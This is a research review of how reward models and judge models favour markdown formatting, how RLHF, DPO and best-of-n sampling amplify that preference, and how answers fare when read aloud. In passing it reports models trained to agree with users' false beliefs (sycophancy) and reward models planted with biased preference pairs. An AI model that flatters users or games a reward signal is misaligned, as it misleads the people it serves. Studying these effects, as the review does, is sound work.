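Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to train the preference for structure out of the reward models by adding examples in which a structured answer lost to an unstructured one. The models then chose the structured answer 10 percentage points less often, but their disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. With only 100 pairs, neither change is statistically clear. Still, removing a preference that people share can make a reward model worse for those people, even if it would help users who see raw formatting symbols in a terminal.

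### Newer judges and the missing screenshot test

Both studies used judge models from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may behave differently. Recent work on bias doesn't always cover formatting. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) examines seven biases, including responses to citations, length and emotional tone, but not markdown. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes formatting and evaluates reward models on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons and on Arena-StyleConflict, a new set of cases from Arena's public votes where style and the voter's preference conflict.

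Neither repeats Soumik's comparison of people and prompted judges on matched pairs. *Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that earlier research on judge bias is not well grounded in human preferences. That criticism applies to a finding based on two people and 30 pairs. A larger study with current judges would be more useful than another list of biases.

Many newer models can process images, but even judges with this ability often receive the answers as text rather than as screenshots, which a developer could provide. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), the judge receives the question's picture as an image but the answer as part of the text prompt. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) also puts both answers in its prompt as text, between markers.

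*VisionThink* (2025) gives three practical reasons for judging entirely in text: language models judged more accurately than vision models, they hallucinated less, and leaving out images made judging cheaper. The judge only had to decide whether a prediction matched a known answer, so layout hardly mattered. The finding dates from mid-2025, and vision models have improved since.

No published experiment seems to give the same judge both the raw text of a chat answer and a screenshot of it. *MUDDLE* (2026) comes closest, presenting the same documents to models as markdown, page images or PDF files. It tests how well models understand the documents, not which answers they prefer, but it shows some practical difficulties in comparing formats. The researchers had to shrink the page images to fit the providers' size limits, so a model might do worse with images simply because the text is harder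 to read. One model could not take PDF files and received extracted text instead.

A test of judges could allow for this by taking two screenshots of each markdown answer, one rendered and one showing the raw characters, and pairing each with a screenshot of the same prose answer. The judge would be reading images in both cases, so a difference between the results would come mainly from layout. If the judge preferred the egg answer only when it was rendered, it would be responding to what a user sees on a web page. If it preferred the answer just as strongly with the bars and number signs showing, it would be rewarding the marks or the order of the text.

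## How training turns a small preference into heavy formatting

The two people in *Judging the Judges* chose markdown 57% of the time, a mild preference. Under ordinary assumptions, though, training on choices like theirs can produce a chat model that formats almost nine answers in ten, including those it sends to terminals and speakers. Training exaggerates whatever preference the reward model has learned, and labels from one display surface contain no information about the others.

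### What labels from one surface can teach

Let u(x, y, s) be the usefulness of answer y to prompt x on display surface s, on the same scale as reward scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses a similar function that includes "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model. The display surface fits this definition. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out a grant for low-income students because most of the customers who rate it are well off.

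Suppose all the raters work on the same rendered page, s0. Their choices then follow

P(A beats B) = σ(u(x, A, s0) − u(x, B, s0))

With enough labels, the reward model's score r(x, y) approaches u(x, y, s0) plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels in every comparison. The score therefore doesn't account for any display surface other than s0.

A simplified version of u makes the gap easier to see:

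u(x, y, s) = q(x, y) + v(s)·f(y)

Here q is the quality of the content, f is 1 for a formatted answer and 0 for a plain one, and v(s) is the value of formatting on surface s. Suppose formatting is worth +0.6 on the rendered page and either +0.6 or −1.2 in a terminal. Raters who see only the page will choose each answer with the same probability in both cases, so neither more of these labels nor a better reward model will distinguish them. The interaction between formatting and surface, v(terminal) − v(page), is therefore not identifiable from these labels.

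Adding more raters won't correct a bias caused by the rating page, because they all use the same one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a similar problem with raters' state while judging. If their working conditions shift all their choices in the same direction, the trained model can learn that shift from the labels.

The labels can still show how the value of formatting depends on the prompt, because prompts vary. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in creative writing. Similarly, a reward model can learn that poems shouldn't have bullets without learning anything about how formatting appears in a terminal.

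Naming the display surface in a prompt teaches the reward model about that surface only if the rater judges the answers for it. A user might write, "I'm reading this in a terminal. How do I boil an egg?" The rater still sees both answers on a rendered page. If the rater picks the one that looks better there, the label again reflects u(x, y, s0), and the reward model learns to score tables higher even when the prompt mentions a terminal. To judge for a terminal, the rater has to look at the raw characters or imagine them.

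Giving the reward model a separate input for the surface wouldn't solve this on its own. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a comparable case with data in which raters judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained three reward models that were given the objective for each label. When each objective appeared only with its own kind of prompt, all three models scored just under 55% on the opposite combinations, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy improved as the training data mixed objectives and prompts more. A "surface" input would probably need the same mixing, with raters judging similar prompts for different surfaces.

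### How optimization exaggerates a preference

Developers train the chat model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, called the reference model. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. If training worked perfectly, the result would be

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

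where π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y, and π*(y | x) is the probability after training. Dividing this expression for a formatted answer by the same expression for an equally good plain one gives a simple rule:

odds of formatting after training = odds before × exp(Δr / β)

Δr is the extra reward for formatting. The odds depend exponentially on Δr/β, and β is usually small, so a modest Δr can change them by a large factor.

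This example uses invented numbers. Formatting is worth +0.6 where software renders it and −1.2 where it doesn't, and 60% of use is on surfaces that render it. Raters who see rendered pages choose the formatted answer σ(0.6), or about 65%, of the time when the answers are otherwise equal. The reward model learns Δr = 0.6. The reference model formats 30% of its answers, which is odds of 0.43. With β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by exp(Δr/β) = exp(6), or about 403, to about 173 to 1. The trained model therefore formats 99.4% of its answers.

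Formatting every answer gives users an average value of 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 1.2 = −0.12 relative to plain text. Never formatting gives 0, and formatting only where software renders it gives 0.6 × 0.6 = +0.36. The reference model, which formatted 30% of its answers everywhere, averaged −0.04, so training made the model worse for users overall. But on the raters' page, the average benefit from formatting rose from 0.18 to 0.60, so a developer who tested the new model with the same raters would conclude that it had improved.

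The final share of formatted answers depends heavily on β, as the same formula shows for other values:

| Raters who choose formatting | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 31% | 33% | 39% | 76% |
| 57% | 36% | 52% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 65% | 44% | 76% | 99% | over 99.9% |

All the cells in the table assume a reference model that formats 30% of its answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) used the smallest β in the table in an experiment. But β means little by itself, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

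*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that RLHF can nearly erase minority preferences even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. The paper calls the extreme case "preference collapse". With no penalty for moving away from the original model, a 51% majority is enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time. Stopping training early reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, because the model is still moving toward the same lopsided target.

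Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, designed to make the model's answers match the proportions in people's preferences. In the invented example, the model would format 65% of answers rather than 99%, but the average value would still be −0.08, because the 65% comes from people looking at a rendered page.

Real answers differ in more than formatting. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general result while studying why models agree with users' false beliefs. It applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks. If a share p of the reference model's answers to a prompt have the trait, then

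change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among answers with the trait, m₀ is the same average among answers without it, and Z is the average over all answers. In the invented example, m₁ is 403 and m₀ is 1, which gives the same rise from 30% to 99.4%.

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the reference model almost always or almost never formats its answers to a prompt, because training has little variation to act on. The averages m₁ and m₀ depend mostly on the highest-scoring answers, especially when β is small. A few formatted answers with very high scores can therefore increase formatting even if formatted answers score lower on average.

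### The biases that *From Lists to Emojis* measured

The most direct experiments on formatting and training date from 2024. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), later published at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, followed bold text and lists from preference labels through to trained chat models. The models in the study are now old.

Zhang and colleagues first looked at existing preference labels. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of winning answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of losing ones, and 38.8% of winning answers contained lists, compared with 31.7% of losing ones. In about 170,000 comparisons that GPT-4 judged for AlpacaEval, 42.8% of winning answers and 16.8% of losing ones contained bold text, while 61.7% of winning answers and 50.0% of losing ones contained lists. Zhang and colleagues conclude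 that GPT-4 generally had a stronger preference for these formats than the human voters did. But the people and GPT-4 judged different answers, and the winning answers were also longer in both datasets, so these figures don't isolate the effect of formatting.

Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled test of models' preference for formatting. For each feature, they took 200 answers that had it, removed only that feature, and asked each judge or reward model to compare the two versions. With ties counted as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold 89.5% of the time, and the reward models FsfairX and ArmoRM preferred it 95.5% and 98% of the time. ArmoRM was almost neutral about lists, at 50.5%, while a model built to compare pairs of answers preferred the version with a list 93.5% of the time. Zephyr, a chat model, preferred bold only 37.5% of the time when they used its own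 probabilities as a reward.

Some of the list figures are uncertain because the main results don't match the wins and ties in the appendix. GPT-4 Turbo's figure is 75.75% in the main results but works out to 71% from the appendix, and Zephyr's is 50% in the main results but works out to 82%.

Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result, but they didn't give people the same matched pairs. The test therefore doesn't show how much people reading a rendered page would share the models' preference.

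### How few examples it takes

Zhang and colleagues then deliberately introduced a preference for formatting. They started with 71,600 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4, and deleted every example that contained the feature they were studying. They added a small number of pairs to the rest, in which the formatted version of an answer always beat the unformatted version. They trained a reward model on each mixture and repeated the 200-pair test.

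| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

Even 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs, so each win rate has a margin of error of several points. But the jump from 51.0% to 71.5% for lists is too large to be due to chance.

So few added pairs were enough partly because of the experiment's design. The two versions in each pair differed only in formatting, the formatted one always won, and Zhang and colleagues had deleted the ordinary examples in which a formatted response might have lost. Real labels are less consistent, so a real dataset may need many more formatted winners to have the same effect, though real datasets also contain many more of them.

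### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which involves no further training. A chat model writes n answers to the same prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. If the answers differed only in formatting and the reward model scored formatted ones higher, the system would return a plain answer only when all n were plain. For a chat model that formats 30% of its answers, the share of returned answers with formatting would rise to 51% with two candidates, 76% with four and 94% with eight.

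Best-of-n sampling picks the answer with the highest score, however small its lead. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* gives an example about why leaves change color in autumn. The reward model FsfairX gave −3.0312 to a long answer with bold text and an invented "autumn hormone", and −3.0468 to a short, correct one. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that difference predicts a nearly even split of 50.4% to 49.6%. Training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the false answer by only about 1.17, but best-of-n sampling would return it every time these were the two candidates.

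Zhang and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling with Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and a reward model whose training data included pairs planted to favor bold and lists. As n grew, the share of chosen answers with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained without the planted pairs.

These increases are smaller than the simple calculation predicts. If every answer had a 42.8% chance of containing bold and bold always won, two candidates would be enough to reach 67%. Content must have decided some of the choices, or the model's answers to a given prompt tended to have similar formatting. In the second case, p(1 − p) would be small for most prompts even though the overall share of answers with bold was near one half.

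### DPO and repeated training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model on pairs of answers without using reward scores in its loss. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(β·log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β·log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

where π is the model in training. This is the reward model's loss from before, with β·log(π/π_ref) in place of r. Reducing it makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model. With ideal data and training, DPO reaches the same solution as the formula for π* above.

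In Zhang and colleagues' offline version, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst. In the online, or iterative, version, they split the 60,000 prompts into three batches. After training on one batch, the updated model wrote the answers for the next. Once a model formats more often, the reward model has more formatted answers to choose from in the next batch.

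They also replaced the reference model after each batch, so the penalty no longer held the model near its original style. In the ideal case, k rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by k. In the invented example with β = 1, the share of formatted answers would rise from 30% to 44% after one round, 59% after two and 72% after three.

For these experiments, Zhang and colleagues used an earlier version of Llama 3 8B that rarely wrote bold text and had not yet been through preference training. They also tested proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method in which a reward model scores new answers throughout training. They had planted a preference for bold text and lists in the reward model by adding 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs to its training data.

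| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Iterative DPO produced more than six times as much bold as offline DPO from the same number of prompts. The win rates in the last column are based on GPT-4's judgments and adjusted for length but not formatting, so some of the apparent improvement may be due to formatting. Scores on the MATH and HumanEval tests, which have checkable answers, changed by less than two points in every run.

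The planted pairs can't explain all of the growth. Zhang and colleagues also list an iterative DPO model that other researchers trained from the same starting point, using a reward model trained without planted pairs. It used bold in 41.5% of its answers, more than any model in their own experiment. Its reward model was trained on a larger set of ordinary preference data, so ordinary labels were apparently enough to produce heavy bolding. A comparable PPO model used bold in only 7.9% of its answers but lists in 57.4%, so the outcome also depends on the reward model and the training method.

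Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the preference. Deleting all pairs that contained bold or lists discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. They got better results by training two scores, one for content and one to absorb formatting, and discouraging the content score from rising or falling with the number of bold words or list items. The preference for bold fell from 89.0% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little loss of accuracy overall. But a score that excludes formatting can't reflect whether formatting suits a particular surface. In the invented example, a model trained on it would still format 30% of its answers on every surface, when the best policy is to format all of them on some surfaces and none on others.

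### What newer studies add

Reward models still seem to respond to presentation. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models and found severe failures in some categories, including categories that involve more than length. The direction of the bias may vary between models. In *reward-lens* (2026), a reward model from the Skywork family penalized formatting while ArmoRM rewarded it. That test used only two pairs of answers, so it justifies little more than checking each reward model individually.

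Shapira and colleagues provide better evidence that a gap in reward predicts how behavior will change. They took questions in which the user held a false belief and, for each one, generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling then increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The study covered only agreement, but researchers could run the same test with formatted and plain answers.

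To study what happens when developers correct one bias at a time, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning with a penalty on length. The model gave shorter answers, as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy did not change. The researchers didn't measure bold or lists, so the experiment doesn't show that a length penalty increases formatting.

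*From Lists to Emojis* compares FsfairX with a version that other researchers had retrained to reduce several biases, but not formatting in particular. After retraining, the model's preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule out a shift of this kind, and they recommend examining the answers a model gives after optimization. For formatting, that would mean counting headings, lists and bold in the trained model's answers, as Zhang and colleagues did.

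### What would weaken the argument

Labels from several surfaces would remove the main assumption, but how much they helped would depend on whether developers recorded which surface each label came from. Suppose that 60% of the invented raters see rendered answers, 40% see raw characters, and the reward model's training data doesn't include the surface. If each rater always picks the more useful answer, formatting wins 60% of the time and the reward model scores it higher, even though its average value is −0.12. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the general result that, when context is hidden, preference learning ranks answers by how often they win rather than by their average usefulness.

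If the raters instead choose with the randomness that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, formatting wins 48% of the time. Training with β = 0.1 would then reduce formatting from 30% to 16%. That is an improvement, but the model still couldn't format for one user and not another. To do that, it would need a reward that depends on the display surface and input that indicates which surface the user has.

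Some prompts already provide that sign. A request for a text message to a landlord shows where the words will appear, and most raters would probably mark down an answer with headings. The identification problem is therefore less severe for such requests than for the egg question, which is worded the same whether it comes from a browser or a kitchen speaker.

A stronger penalty would also limit the growth of formatting. With β = 1, the invented model formats 44% of its answers instead of 99%. But the penalty also limits everything else the model could learn from the reward, including accuracy and clarity, so developers have a reason to keep it weak. Zhang and colleagues used β = 0.1 for DPO and started at β = 0.01 for PPO.

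Finally, heavy formatting may do little harm on other surfaces. In the invented example, always formatting is worse than never formatting only if the harm where software doesn't render it is greater than 0.9. If the harm were 0.3, always formatting would average +0.24, and matching the surface would add only another 0.12. With the original harm of 1.2, always formatting does as well as never formatting once two-thirds of use is on surfaces that render it. Preference labels from a web page don't measure the harm on other surfaces or the share of use on each. Measuring the harm requires tests with people who read or listen to answers on those other surfaces, and measuring the share requires records of where people use the answers.

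## Voice: the same answer read and heard

The harm a written style can do is easiest to measure in voice, because researchers can give the same words to readers and listeners and compare their ratings. In these tests, listeners complain mostly about length. Symbols read aloud can also bother them, but how much depends on the speech system, and few studies separate the effect of symbols from that of length.

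### From written answer to speech

Most voice assistants work in stages. A speech recognizer turns the user's question into text, a language model writes an answer, and a text-to-speech (TTS) system reads the answer aloud. Some newer systems generate speech directly, but *Ready to Speak* (Thonet, Rozen and Besacier, 2026) describes the staged design as dominant. In that design, any formatting the language model writes goes to the TTS system along with the words.

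A TTS system usually normalizes text before producing sound, turning forms such as "$3.45" into words. Thonet and colleagues note that this step varies a lot between systems and that small ones, such as those in robots, often do much less normalization. Whether a system drops the asterisks around a bold phrase or pronounces them, the listener doesn't learn that the phrase was bold.

Lists and tables need new wording for speech, as well as the removal of symbols. *Voxtral* (2025) gives the instructions its researchers used to turn written test questions into speech. These instructions change bullets to "first", "second" and "lastly", collapse nested bullets into one level, and remove markdown symbols. The egg table needs a full rewrite, such as "six minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a firm one", because a listener can't see which column a number is in. A web address read in full is a string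 of letters and slashes that few people could write down.

Researchers often count the characters that cause these problems, which they call non-vocalizable content. *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024) counts brackets, vertical bars, asterisks, number signs and similar marks. It also counts percent and dollar signs, which many speech systems read correctly, so a high count only suggests a problem.

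To estimate how much is lost when answers are read aloud, Thonet and colleagues had one program speak each answer and another transcribe it. For a coffee-shop assistant, the character error rate was 22.8% for a model's ordinary answers and 5.1% for answers written to be spoken. These figures probably overstate the difference, because if the speech system reads "$3.45" perfectly and the transcriber writes the price out in words, the mismatch still counts as an error.

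Even when an answer is read aloud perfectly, a listener has less control than a reader. Woo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Verbalize, then Speak*, point out that listeners can't choose sections to skip or return to. The main synthetic voice in Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), *Same Words, Different Judgments*, spoke about 158 words a minute. At that speed, a 182-word answer, the average for GPT-4 Turbo in Cho and colleagues' tests, lasts 69 seconds. A reader who only wants the time for a firm yolk can find it in a table at a glance, but a listener has to wait for it, and replaying the answer takes just as long.

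Listeners can't ignore clutter. In one of Broukhim and colleagues' examples, an answer recommended something light to watch, then went on to an invented continuation of the conversation. Readers gave this answer 68 out of 100 and the other answer 66, while listeners gave them 34 and 75. This was one of the three prompts out of 100 on which readers and listeners differed most, so the usual effect is much smaller.

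### Eighty answers, read and heard

Cho and colleagues ran the most direct test of changing the surface while keeping the text fixed. They chose 80 questions that someone might ask a voice assistant, generated answers with GPT-4, and converted the answers to speech with Amazon Polly. Three annotators rated each answer. Every annotator did both a reading task and a listening task, in random order. In the listening task, they had to hear the whole answer before the rating form appeared.

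The ratings run from 0 to 2. For length and amount of information, "too little" and "too much" both score 0.

| Quality rated | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Only the last three differences are statistically significant. Annotators gave 90% of the low marks for length because the answer was too long, and 87.5% of the low marks for information because there was too much of it. Listeners found the answers as helpful as readers did, but almost every answer got full marks, so the three-point scale could easily have missed a small loss in helpfulness.

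Cho and colleagues write that the two tasks differed only in how the annotators received the question and answer, but they don't say whether the reading page rendered markdown. If it didn't, the readers saw raw symbols too, and the test would understate how much better the answers work on a rendered page than aloud. They also don't report how much markdown the 80 answers contained or whether they removed any before sending the text to Polly. The result is good evidence that people want shorter answers when they listen, but weak evidence about formatting.

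Developers train on comparisons more often than on ratings, so it also matters whether readers and listeners prefer the same answer. Broukhim and colleagues tested this with 100 prompts from PRISM, a public collection of conversations with chat models. About nine people read each pair of answers and about nine others heard it. The two groups' average ratings favored the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, close to chance.

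The 53% figure doesn't establish that readers and listeners really disagree. On a subset of 30 prompts, two random halves of the readers agreed on only 54% of winners, and two halves of the listeners on 56%. Many of the pairs were close. A full panel should be steadier than half of one, so some of the disagreement between readers and listeners may be real. Better evidence of a real difference is that the effect of listening varied from prompt to prompt by more than chance would explain. On average, listening favored neither answer, so a developer couldn't correct readers' labels for voice by subtracting a fixed amount.

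The study also leaves out much of how markdown can affect speech. The researchers checked the recordings and replaced any that had mispronunciations or other audible faults, which probably removed some of the answers that TTS handled worst.

### Separating length from formatting

A listener who dislikes a heavily formatted answer may be reacting to its formatting or its length. Woo and colleagues come closest to separating the two. They had people listen to answers to 60 questions and rate them from 1 to 5. One version of each answer was a model's ordinary step-by-step solution, read aloud as written. In another, a second model rewrote the solution for speech.

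For school math problems, the ordinary solutions contained between 9 and 75 non-vocalizable characters on average, depending on the model, and the rewritten ones contained almost none. Listeners rated the ordinary solutions 4.55 for naturalness and the rewritten ones 4.62, a difference well within the margin of error. The rewritten solutions scored higher for conciseness, at 4.40 against 3.72. The speech system, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts, probably handled the symbols well, but it couldn't shorten the solutions. With a cruder speech system, the naturalness scores might have been further apart.

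Other comparisons suggest that form matters even when length hardly differs. When a prompt from Cho and colleagues asked for three animals that lay eggs, a listener preferred a sentence naming chickens, ducks and turkeys to a numbered list of a chicken, a frog and a turtle. The absence of a list was a reason in 12% of the cases where listeners preferred the researchers' best Falcon model to a version given only instructions and examples, and in 29% of the cases where they preferred it to GPT-4. Some of these reasons came from the listeners' explanations, and the researchers added others after looking through the answers.

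In Thonet and colleagues' listening test, longer answers tended to score higher. Fourteen people heard answers to 20 coffee-shop questions in the same voice and rated how natural each sounded, from 0 to 100. Reference answers written for speech averaged 94.7. Answers from a model trained with FaST, the researchers' preferred method, averaged 68.3, and those from a model that had only been instructed to write for speech averaged 51.4. In an answer about banana bread, the instructed model gave the price as "$3.45", while the reference answer spelled out the price in words and added a sentence about the brown butter drizzle.

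The extra sentence confounds the comparison, because listeners may have liked the detail as well as the wording. They may also have known which answer was the reference. Avoiding symbols doesn't guarantee natural speech, since the FaST model gave the same price as "three point forty-five dollars".

People can prefer longer answers in larger samples too. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 3.5 points higher out of 100 with listeners and 4.9 points higher with readers. Gosai and colleagues found that voters on Scale's voice leaderboards also preferred longer answers, both written and spoken. These findings and those of Cho and colleagues can both be true, because Cho and colleagues asked whether an answer was too long, while the other two studies recorded which answers people rated higher or voted for. People can find an answer too long and still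 prefer it because it contains more.

Listeners sometimes prefer a different answer than readers do because of length. One PRISM user asked for an interesting fact about fish. Readers preferred an answer with three facts to one with a single fact, by 82 to 48, and one reader praised it for giving facts "as requested". Listeners preferred the single-fact answer, by 91 to 58, and one complained that the longer answer had gone off course.

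### Training on what listeners choose

If readers' labels don't carry over to voice, developers can collect labels from listeners. Cho and colleagues did this for SpeechPref, a dataset of about 20,000 pairs of answers. To get a wide range of styles, they used three models, four sets of instructions and three levels of randomness, and added human-written answers from the original dataset. The 71 annotators could only listen, and had to hear both answers in full, in random order, before choosing one and explaining why.

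Every label therefore comes from the surface where people would use the answer. But the annotators could consult a list of suggested criteria, which may have made their choices more uniform than those of ordinary users. Thonet and colleagues also object that the labels mix helpfulness with suitability for speech. That makes SpeechPref less useful for studying formatting, but it isn't a flaw in training data for a voice assistant, which needs both.

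Cho and colleagues used SpeechPref to train two small models, OLMo and Falcon, each with 7 billion parameters. They also wrote instructions for the model, based on advice for radio journalists, to use simple sentences, avoid lists and parentheses, and stop after three to five steps to ask whether the user was ready for more. A longer version added sample answers. The table gives averages per answer; the training column is for DPO.

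| | Original | Instructions and samples | Training | All of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, words | 211 | 109 | 175 | 96 |
| OLMo, non-vocalizable characters | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Falcon, words | 45 | 48 | 41 | 51 |
| Falcon, non-vocalizable characters | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, words | 182 | 40 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo, non-vocalizable characters | 35.1 | 0.3 | – | – |

GPT-4 Turbo clearly stopped using markdown, going from 19 non-vocalizable characters per 100 words to about 1. OLMo's rate fell much less, from 4.4 to 3.0, and its answers had fewer symbols mainly because they were shorter. Falcon's answers were already short and plain. With training, instructions and samples together, they became slightly longer and had slightly more symbols, yet listeners still preferred them to the original model's. Something else must have improved, and the explanations often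 mention follow-up questions and a more conversational tone.

In listening tests with 60 pairs each, every method beat the original model, by 13.5 to 56.7 percentage points (the share of wins minus the share of losses). The full combination also beat instructions and samples alone, by 19.2 points for OLMo and 10 for Falcon. Sixty pairs are too few to be confident of leads that small, so this is at best weak evidence that training adds something to a good prompt.

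The paper's abstract reports that listeners preferred the combined method's answers to the original model's, or called a tie, in 76.2% of comparisons on average. The introduction gives 75.3% for what seems to be the same result. The difference is about one comparison in 120, so it may be left over from a revision or come from a different way of averaging. The paper also reports 88.3% for GPT-4 with instructions and samples but no preference training. All three figures include ties, so they overstate how often listeners preferred the new answers.

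Cho and colleagues also favor training because instructions don't always work. GPT-4 still produced lists or other non-vocalizable content in 13.6% of its answers after they told it not to, compared with 1.2% for the trained Falcon. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the table, where Falcon's answers average more non-vocalizable characters than GPT-4's. Perhaps the percentages count only obvious formatting, while the averages include every stray bracket.

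### One model for reading and listening

A developer would usually prefer one model for both text and voice, but a reward learned only from listeners would contain no information about what readers want.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, took measurements for both reading and listening, using a Japanese model that takes speech as input and writes text for a text-to-speech system to read aloud. Their training pairs favored answers in a spoken style. Some pairs were translated from SpeechPref, so part of the training relied on the preferences of people who had listened to English.

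SpokenElyza, which tests the model for speech, is based on an existing set of 100 Japanese tasks. Removing tasks that make no sense aloud, such as editing a string of text, left 36. A language model rewrote the reference answers in a spoken style, and a native speaker listened to each and corrected it where necessary. Two answers were still too long, so the spoken test has 34 items. The written test uses all 36 with their original reference answers.

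SpokenElyza's rubric runs from 1 to 5. An answer with serious errors scores 1, and one with partial errors scores 2. An accurate answer scores 3 if it contains markdown, bullets, web addresses or phrases such as "as shown below". It scores 4 if it is ready to be read aloud, and 5 if it is also especially easy to follow by ear.

| | Speech score | Words | Non-vocalizable content | Written score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
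| Original model | 2.91 | 326 | 13.5% | 3.97 |
| Spoken-style prompt | 2.94 | 66 | 3.7% | – |
| Training | 2.97 | 302 | 12.7% | 3.78 |
| Training and prompt | 3.44 | 78 | 3.2% | – |

The prompt shortened the answers and removed most of the symbols, but on its own it hardly raised the speech score. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because it made the untrained model cut its answers too short. Training made little difference without the prompt, but with the prompt the score rose by 0.53, equivalent to about half of the 34 answers gaining one point each.

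The written score fell by 5%. A switch to spoken style can't explain much of the loss, because without the prompt the trained model still wrote long answers full of formatting. Some of the loss probably came from the training method. When the researchers updated the model's top four layers instead of selected parts of every layer, the written score fell further, to 3.61. There is also some sign of a conflict in making one reward serve both written and spoken answers, because giving more weight to the preference pairs tended to lower the written score with two of the three datasets.

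Zhao and colleagues' study shows that a prompt can switch one model between two quite different writing styles. It doesn't show what readers would lose if they got the 78-word spoken answers, because it doesn't report a written score with the spoken-style prompt (the missing cells in the table).

Qwen2.5-32B, a language model, produced the speech score by reading the model's answers as text and applying the rubric. Nobody listened to the answers, so mispronounced names couldn't affect the score. Unlike the usual instructions for judge models, the rubric specifies which surface to consider. But it limits an accurate answer to a score of 3 if it contains markdown, even though a good speech system might not read the markdown aloud. The listeners in Woo and colleagues' study barely minded symbols, so this penalty may be too large for some systems.

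Judge models that process audio are now available. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, ratings from three such models correlated at about 0.7 with listeners' average ratings. That is close enough to be useful, though the recordings had few faults to detect.

A single style can also reduce accuracy. Woo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give short, speakable answers directly. Its accuracy fell from 92.7% to 68.7% on school math and from 50.7% to 22.0% on college science. Its math answers averaged 45 words, which left little room to work through a problem. When the original model wrote out its full working and a second model rewrote it for speech, accuracy was 93.2% on math and 47.4% on science. Current models often reason at length before they begin the answer, so a short spoken style would probably reduce their accuracy less.

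Rewriting also adds delay. In Woo and colleagues' tests, the second model waited about 8 seconds before it could begin, or 2.7 seconds if it rewrote each part of the reasoning as it arrived. Thonet and colleagues found that rewriting a finished answer raised its score for TTS-friendliness from 3.84 to 4.92 out of 5 but increased the time needed to produce it from 1.6 to 3.4 seconds.

### Voice arenas

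Voice leaderboards collect votes from people who hear the answers, so they might rank models differently from text leaderboards. The best comparison comes from Scale's Voice Showdown, where Gosai and colleagues ranked three models on both their written and spoken answers. Users spoke their questions in both cases. Both lists set Qwen 3 Omni's score at 1000, so only the gaps between models are comparable.

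| Model | Written | Spoken | Written, style control | Spoken, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 1019 | 1059 | 1015 | 1102 |
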